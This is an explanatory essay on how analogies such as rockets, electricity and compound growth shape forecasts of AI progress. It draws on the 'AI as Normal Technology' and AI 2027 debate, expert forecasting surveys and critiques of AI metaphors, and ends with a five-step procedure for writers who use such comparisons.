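The university's article also shows how easily exponential growth misleads people. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The actual total is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

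### Opinions and dates

None of these experiments shows whether comparing AI to a rocket makes people expect it sooner. The crime experiments measured which policies people preferred, Ahrens and colleagues measured support for an intervention, and Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI. Meikle asked for dates but didn't vary a comparison.

His last experiment came closest. He told 909 people that the number of jobs in which computers helped or replaced humans was growing each year by a fixed amount, by 10% or by 50%. They then rated their agreement with a prediction that computers would help with or take over essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, respectively. Agreement averaged 3.99 for the slowest growth and 3.63 for the fastest. But the fastest growth also came with the earliest date. A given change is at least as likely to happen by 4516 as by 2055, so the lower score doesn't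 show that people misunderstood the growth.

Meikle also explained his subject with two comparisons about speed. In one, a woman from the 1700s would find little surprising 3,000 years in the past but would be astonished 300 years in the future. In the other, a disease whose cases double every day has infected less than 1% of humanity after 27 days and everyone a week later. He didn't test whether either comparison changes anyone's estimate.

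A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same facts about AI progress, either compared to a rocket, a car or steam power, or stated in plain figures. Participants would then estimate when AI will be able to do a clearly defined task. If the effect were as small as most in the metaphor research, detecting it would take about 400 people per group. Participants would also have to say separately whether anyone could slow AI down, because a comparison might change one belief but not the other. Someone who reads Hinton's remark about a fast car with no steering wheel might want stricter rules for AI without changing their estimate of when it will do their job.

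## Do comparisons change forecasts?

Forecasters use comparisons more deliberately than most people do. They often start with a set of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. They use the outcomes of those cases to make a first estimate, then adjust it for whatever is different this time. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, might ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took before relying on the builder's schedule.

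An analogy can determine which reference class a forecaster picks. Anyone who likens AI to electricity will start from a timescale of decades. Inventors built electric motors in the late 1800s, but according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, the motors didn't transform factories until about fifty years later. Owners had to redesign the whole factory, giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the machines to suit the flow of work, rather than just replace one big steam engine with one big electric motor. If AI took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, it would transform offices in the early 2070s.

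Someone who compares AI progress to compound growth will base a forecast on its doubling time. If the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 doubles every four months, it will reach a working year around July 2028.

These estimates are more than 40 years apart, but both could be right. The 2070s estimate is for when offices will have reorganised around AI, and the 2028 estimate is for when a model will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a year.

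Even a comparison with electricity can start from different inventions. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI most resembles a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but the effect faded once the market was full. Dynamos led to a long series of further inventions, and microscopes helped scientists make discoveries, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth. If the effect stops after ten years, workers end up about 10% more productive than they would have been, but if it lasts 30 years, they end up about 35% more productive. The productivity figures for the first ten years would be the same in both cases.

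New technologies may also be spreading faster than earlier ones did. The IMF (2025) reports that productivity gains from information and communication technology were faster and larger than the early gains from steam, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. If so, a forecaster who averages steam, electricity and computers would underestimate how fast AI will spread.

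### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the electricity comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

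*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on the delay between a new capability and its effects. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with programming. Researchers develop language models, companies build code editors that use them, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually software may become extremely personalised. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, institutions may have to change their rules or structure, which a better model can't do for them.

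Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this evidence at length before disputing it. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could only safely expand their testing a little at a time.

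Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Many readers had become more sympathetic to this view after GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor said these readers might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt the thesis.

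That is consistent, but it means their main claim can be tested against figures on how people and organisations use AI, not against a chart of benchmark scores. They also admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it argues that they looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis tools. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

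Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned figures of this kind, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Both objections are fair. The 76% counts a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month the same as one who consults it for every patient, and neither that figure nor the number of hours shows how much the answers changed what the doctors did.

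The project's forecast depends on early adoption by only a few groups, mainly AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies automate their own research, progress could accelerate while most offices still work as they did. The fifty-year delay in electrifying factories is weak evidence against that possibility, since AI companies are good at using AI and can adopt a new model immediately.

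The project also rejects the idea that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, some with only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that people may start with abilities that AI lacks, perhaps including some from evolution. The answer was that an AI that had already learned to walk in a robot body might bring similar advantages to driving. This is a guess about future AI, and the driverless cars of the past two decades didn't have that advantage.

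Both sides also use history to judge AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the field is stuck, because one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. In the same discussion, the project replied that vehicles went from oxcarts to bullet trains while their wheels stayed round, and pointed to estimates that AI gets about twice as efficient each year with the same computing power.

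In its reply, the AI Futures Project compares the whole dispute to the early debate over Covid. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided commentators into "growthers", who extended the curve of cases, and "base-raters", who expected the world to change slowly because it usually does. The growthers were right. But Cowen also noted that base rates are often more reliable than expert opinion, and the AI Futures Project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It says it is only asking people not to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. That is reasonable advice about preparing for a danger, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between extending the curve and relying on base rates.

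### How far apart are they?

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of *AI 2027*'s authors in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. At a two-day workshop, several of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

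| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon match experts on most existing benchmarks? | Yes | Yes |
| Do high scores mean AI can do the job? | No, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Not directly, but some scores are important evidence about automating AI research |
| Can a company build strong AGI in the lab? | No, it will need feedback from the real world | Yes, and more likely than not within ten years |
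| How quickly will the effects spread? | Gradually, as with electricity or the internet | Gradually until AI nears strong AGI, then very quickly |

They barely disagreed about capabilities over the next few years. They thought AI might match the best humans on every benchmark in three leading companies' reports by 2027 or 2028, and might even solve ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that test under its organisers' standard conditions, and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

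Beyond those years, they disagree about what AI will be able to do as well as how fast it will diffuse. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that in *AI 2027* superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research lab, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchange between research and use. If strong AGI can only come from years of real-world use, slow diffusion will delay the technology as well as its effects.

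The statement also reported that the *AI 2027* authors had moved their estimates for strong AGI later. Their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario in April, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by November.

### One forecast, three doubling times

The choice between two versions of the same trend can affect a forecast almost as much as the choice between using a trend and using a comparison with electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, collected forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. On 20 April that horizon was 1.5 hours, with 255 days of the year left. If it doubles every T days, it will reach 1.5 × 2^(255/T) hours by 31 December.

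| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 3.4 hours |
| 4 months | Later readings in 2026 | 6.4 hours |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 11 hours |

The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, exactly what the oldest trend gives, but this doesn't show that they used that trend. Some may have started from the faster trend and expected it to slow down. The median can also be a number that few experts forecast. If two experts expect two hours, two expect seven and one expects 3.4, the median is 3.4, although four of the five expect something else.

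On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The horizon then had to grow only 10% more to match the experts' median, with almost eight months left. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, that would take about four weeks. METR had evaluated the model in March, so the starting figure of 1.5 hours was already out of date as a measure of what AI could do. A forecaster who trusted that figure would have started too low, even with the best doubling time.

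The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

A group that expected rapid progress was better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts were close to the results on several benchmarks, but less accurate on AI's place in the economy and in public opinion.

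| What they forecast for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems, where human experts score 1 (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
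| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training.

Epoch AI was puzzled that software scores hadn't come closer to 90%. Faulty tests are a likely explanation. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed, over a quarter of the benchmark, found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model might have struggled to get much above 84% by solving the problems properly. The forecasters may have overestimated the quality of the test rather than the progress of AI.

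### Better AI, but little upheaval

In a November 2026 essay, the commentator Richard Hanania separates two predictions that people in the AI industry often make together. The first is that AI would get much better very fast, which he thinks was clearly right. The second is that it would transform the world, and he asks where the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life are.

The journalist Derek Thompson reached a similar conclusion, writing that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising. In 2021, years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say he has conceded that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

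*AI 2027* itself overestimated both the pace of events and how much AI would speed up AI research. Its authors estimated, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts, that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about a year and a half, which is still very fast. They also estimated that the speedup in AI research had reached only 17% of what they expected. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which may have narrowed this gap, at least at that company. The smaller speedup is more damaging to the scenario than the slower pace of events, because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research.

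Hanania's distinction is useful, but revenue complicates it. Revenue is more a measure of use than of capability, and even enthusiasts forecast only about half of actual revenue. National growth and employment figures are also averages, so they may barely move when small parts of the economy change a lot. And a forecast of upheaval in 2028 hasn't failed just because the upheaval hasn't happened by 2026. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said that history gives reason to doubt a transformation within a year or two. The figures so far support him on that, but they can't yet show whether a transformation would take eight years or 50.

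Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, describes the disagreement as one about which evidence to trust. People who see AI as a normal technology, including him, prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to save or destroy the world listen to the industry. One of his critics extrapolates METR's time horizons, Epoch's index and RE-Bench, and gets very short timelines. These people extrapolate different indicators, so each could forecast their own correctly and still disagree with the others about what is coming.

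### How the question is worded

Experts' forecasts can shift by decades when a question is worded differently. The research group AI Impacts asks some of the AI researchers it surveys about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

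In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labor only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap is puzzling because an occupation appears to be a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Question order may partly explain it, since respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before forecasting full automation. Some people also dispute that an occupation is just a set of tasks. Even with these explanations, it isn't safe to quote either date alone as the year when experts expect AI to match people.

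FRI has faced a different complaint about its three scenarios for AI's capabilities at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked respondents which would best match reality. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A critic called this extremely aggressive for the slowest option and objected that respondents couldn't choose "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that the slow scenario would still be the "best matching" one if progress were slower, and that some respondents thought it had already happened.

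The critic's objection is plausible, since the word "slow" suggests that even slower progress would be unusual. But unlike the gap in the AI Impacts surveys, the objection doesn't show that the wording changed anyone's answer. Testing that would require giving similar experts a version whose slowest scenario describes less progress.

The same question drew a separate criticism. The institute had asked what percentage of its panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then presented the average answers as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress. An expected share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. In response, the institute corrected its report to match the question it had asked.

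The largest wording effect comes from another survey by the institute, published in 2023, about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of familiar events, such as being struck by lightning. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to testing comparisons, because people could measure the risk against those events. But the answer format changed too, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the examples.

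### What caused the errors?

These surveys show that wording matters and that forecasters have erred in both directions. Analogies may have caused the errors, but this is an inference, and the forecasters' own explanations often suggest a simpler cause. In the revenue forecasts for 2025, many people multiplied the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion by two or three. Epoch AI later put the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. These forecasters used a growth trend as their reference class and still guessed too low because the trend accelerated.

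When predicting Cybench scores, some forecasters ignored the existing trend because the tasks sounded hard. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish scores that made their models look dangerous. Comparing AI to a rocket or to electricity would not have corrected this second belief, because it was about companies' incentives.

Forecasters' accuracy wasn't closely related to their long-run expectations either. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the year. Someone who thinks benchmarks have little to do with real work can expect rapid gains on them and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

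Written explanations could show which reference classes forecasters use, but few people provide them. Only 33 of the 421 forecasters explained their revenue forecast, and most of their explanations were vague. Some said they had extended previous trends but not which ones. A randomised experiment would be more informative. Researchers could assign some forecasters to start from the spread of electricity and others from a doubling time, and later check which group had been more accurate.

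## Should writers drop these comparisons or use them differently?

Comparisons about the speed of AI go out of date quickly, and research on metaphor suggests that they change readers' minds only slightly. A writer could reasonably give the figures and leave out the comparison. Several critics have argued for something close to this, though they make exceptions.

### The case for dropping them

In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) listed ten comparisons that people had used to discuss AI risk, including an octopus, a sorcerer's apprentice and an engineered virus. He complained that such comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems, yet make it sound as if the speaker has a detailed model of them. He asked for "object-level arguments" instead, meaning arguments about the AI systems themselves.

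Barnett also thinks people choose comparisons to suit their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra had likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. Either animal can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Writers describing the speed of AI progress can likewise pick a rocket to alarm people or the steam engine to calm them.

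Barnett doesn't object to comparisons that only explain an idea or show how someone pictures it. He also accepts past cases as evidence if the writer looks for all the relevant ones. By that standard, a forecaster who cites the slow spread of electricity should also count the technologies that spread quickly.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak distrusts AI metaphors because they can be literally true and still mislead. One example in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (Barak, 2023) is the "stochastic parrot". The largest version of GPT-3 was only a slightly better parrot than a version less than a tenth its size. It guessed the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly with a probability of about 18%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. But it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94% accuracy, compared with 9%. Subtraction is an especially dramatic example, but someone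 who judged the models only as parrots could have missed a large gain in capability.

Amber Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that terms like "super intelligence" distort people's understanding of AI, misdirect public concern and derail legislation. Sinha was responding partly to a speech at the United Nations in which President Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. "Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, is another example. It suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse, but Sinha says a model does exactly the same thing when it is right as when it is wrong. An official who thinks of false statements as lapses might wait for a fix instead of planning for errors.

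Sinha is right that "hallucination" is a poor description, but the essay doesn't offer enough evidence that such words derail the law. The experiments on crime metaphors found a small effect at best. Sinha also criticises reports of the Hugging Face attack for phrases such as "rogue agency". Calmer words might be more accurate, but the attack would be just as serious.

### Can anyone avoid them?

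Sinha's own term for a language model is "text-prediction engine". "Engine" is also a metaphor, and "text prediction" leaves out much of what the parrot comparison conveys.

Barnett had similar trouble. In place of the alien and chimpanzee analogies, he wrote that he expected AIs to be "born directly into our society" and to befriend hundreds of millions of people. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this makes AIs sound like children, so readers will expect them to grow up well if people treat them kindly. The commenter thought hidden analogies were worse than open ones, which readers can see and challenge. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to be evocative, not an argument. That is a fair defence, but he still needed an analogy to get his view across, despite being a critic of them.

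David Manheim raised another objection, about speed, in a comment on a copy of the post titled *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He noted that Barnett had called his own picture a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". The word "straightforward" suggests that linear growth is simpler or more natural than exponential growth. For AI's time horizon, it isn't clear what a straight line would mean, because the trend looks straight on a chart where each step up the vertical axis doubles the value but curves steeply upwards on an ordinary chart.

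Measurements also rely on comparisons to familiar things. METR measures time horizons in hours of skilled human work, so "a 12-hour horizon" may make readers wrongly picture an employee who works from morning until night.

James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower, and engineers have used the unit for two centuries without much confusion. People understand that it compares engines to horses only in power. But horsepower now has a fixed definition, while the time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose and whom it timed, so a writer who uses the time horizon has more to explain.

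Even a definition that avoids comparisons can steer policy. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI cites research finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by how closely its performance resembles a human's. According to that research, the policymakers' kind of definition might draw their attention towards future threats.

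A complete ban is therefore impractical, but Barnett's objection to resting an argument on an analogy still applies. One commenter proposed treating analogies as weak evidence, below reference classes and proper models, and added that the harder an analogy is to counter with a different one, the more it resembles a reference class. Anyone can counter the rocket analogy with the steam engine. METR's past measurements are harder to counter, though people can still argue about which years to include.

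### Keeping them within limits

In *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, the writer Alberto Romero complains about how people use AI metaphors once they become popular. He recalls that "stochastic parrot" taught him something when he first heard it, but after two years of seeing it everywhere, he thought it had come to signal whose side the speaker was on. He says the other side does the same when it calls people who want regulation "modern Luddites".

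Romero would keep such comparisons but add context and admit where they stop applying. He knows nobody will do this every time, so he asks for it at least occasionally. He also quotes Sam Altman's remark that most people talk far too much about how AI resembles earlier technologies and too little about how it differs. Knowing this did not stop Altman from later telling readers that AI was past the event horizon.

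Maas advises policymakers to improve how they choose and check metaphors instead of looking for the correct one. He says they should ask which metaphor a discussion relies on, what others were available, which features the chosen one brings out or hides, and what it implies for regulation. That includes which groups would support a policy framed that way and which existing agency would be in charge.

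These questions would expose most of the flaws in the rocket and guardrail comparisons. But claims about speed also require asking when the speaker made the comparison and what would show it to be false.

Brake's *The Metaphor is the Message* quotes a warning by the scientists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that "the price of metaphor is eternal vigilance". A journalist with an hour to finish an article doesn't have time for that, but could follow a short procedure.

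1. Name the quantity that the comparison describes.
2. Give the date and source of the figures.
3. Say where the likeness ends.
4. Offer a second comparison that points the other way.
5. Name the result that would make you drop the first one.

The first step follows Barak, who would replace "AI is like X" with "This aspect of AI is like X". The length of the tasks AI can do, its revenue and its number of users each grow at a rate readers can look up, while AI as a whole has no speed. Dating the figures lets a later reader check whether the premise still holds.

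A caveat about an analogy has to be specific to be useful. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises stock phrases such as "a single study showed", which can still make a result sound too certain. "No analogy is perfect" is just as unhelpful. The writer should identify the similarity that the conclusion depends on. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a list of comparisons for use in debates, gives the example of someone who argues that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it may do more harm than good. This argument works only if AI resembles cigarettes in the ways that justify regulating them.

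In reply to Barnett, Chris Leong suggested that writers pair their preferred analogy with a plausible rival, then explain why theirs is better or where between the two the truth lies. The argument over Cotra's chimpanzee shows how this can help. One reader objected that the golden retriever was the more selective choice, since people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that training selects AI models for good behaviour, which is closer to breeding dogs than to taking an animal from the wild. By then they were discussing how developers train AI, as Barnett had wanted from the start.

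For claims about speed, both comparisons should describe the same quantity, or neither will test the other.

The final step is the hardest, because writers must say in advance how they could be wrong. Barak comes close to this with his own metaphor. He thinks human learning is a better guide to modern AI than statistics is. If so, models should benefit greatly from studying material in a carefully planned order, as pupils do. He kept the metaphor but told readers he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of that benefit.

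Officials have more reason than journalists to take this step, because a law can stay in force long after the view of technology that inspired it is out of date. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. As Maas notes, the Soviet Union developed a system that could put them in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. An official who writes a comparison into a rule on AI could add a date for reviewing it.

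### The rocket, rewritten

Take the sentence "AI is a rocket that has left the launch pad". It names no quantity, and "has left the launch pad" implies that nobody can stop AI now. After all five steps, it might read:

According to METR, the longest software tasks that the best AI models could complete half the time took a skilled person about four minutes in March 2023 and about 12 hours in February 2026. By that measure, AI has gained speed like a rocket after lift-off. But companies can still stop training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of theirs in the summer of 2026. Progress could also level off, as the airspeed record did. Writers should drop the rocket comparison if tests with longer tasks show that the task length has less than doubled over a year.

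The threshold of one doubling a year is a judgment call, but it is defensible because it is well below even the slower growth that METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

The new version is about ten times as long as the old one, and people won't repeat it in conversation. It also loses the sense that it is too late to decide, which gave the original much of its force. The evidence contradicts that part, so a careful writer shouldn't want it back. The loss of urgency is more serious. Growth this fast is startling, but a reader who goes straight on to pauses and the airspeed record may soon stop being startled. Leong worried about this too, since most people need something concrete to picture, and writers who give up vivid images will be competing with others who haven't.

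The passage also wouldn't fit in a headline. Most health stories make their main causal claim in the headline or the first two sentences, which are also the parts people share most, according to *Claims of causality in health news*. If articles about AI are similar, many people will see the comparison without its limits. A headline could still read "On one measure, AI has been gathering speed like a rocket", which is only one word longer than the original and leaves out the launch pad.

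### Would readers notice the limits?

No published experiment seems to have tested this procedure on readers. The nearest research is about caveats in science news. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in which people read news reports with or without caveats, such as a line saying that more research was needed. Readers thought the researchers sounded more cautious when the report included caveats, and found it just as interesting and easy to understand.

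Journalists don't seem to avoid cautious material either. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* looked at 428 press releases that made causal claims from correlational research. News outlets covered 63% of those with caveats and 47% of those without. The caveats weren't assigned at random, so they may not have caused the difference. However, caution may reduce a story's reach online. Across more than two million social media posts about scientific findings, people shared the less certain posts less often.

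These results suggest that writers can state limits without boring people, but they don't show that stating limits corrects a comparison. Readers can respond to a caveat about a medical finding by believing the finding a little less. The rewritten passage is harder because they have to accept what the rocket implies about rate but reject what it implies about control. Order could matter as well. If metaphors work best when they appear early, as the crime experiments suggest, a warning may come too late when the rocket is in the headline, and a rocket placed after the figures may have very little effect.

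Researchers who tested the rocket comparison against plain figures could give a third group the rewritten passage and question everyone again a month later. If the rewritten passage and the plain figures led to the same answers both times, writers might as well leave the rocket out. If readers of the rewritten passage remembered the figures better, the comparison would be worth the extra words.
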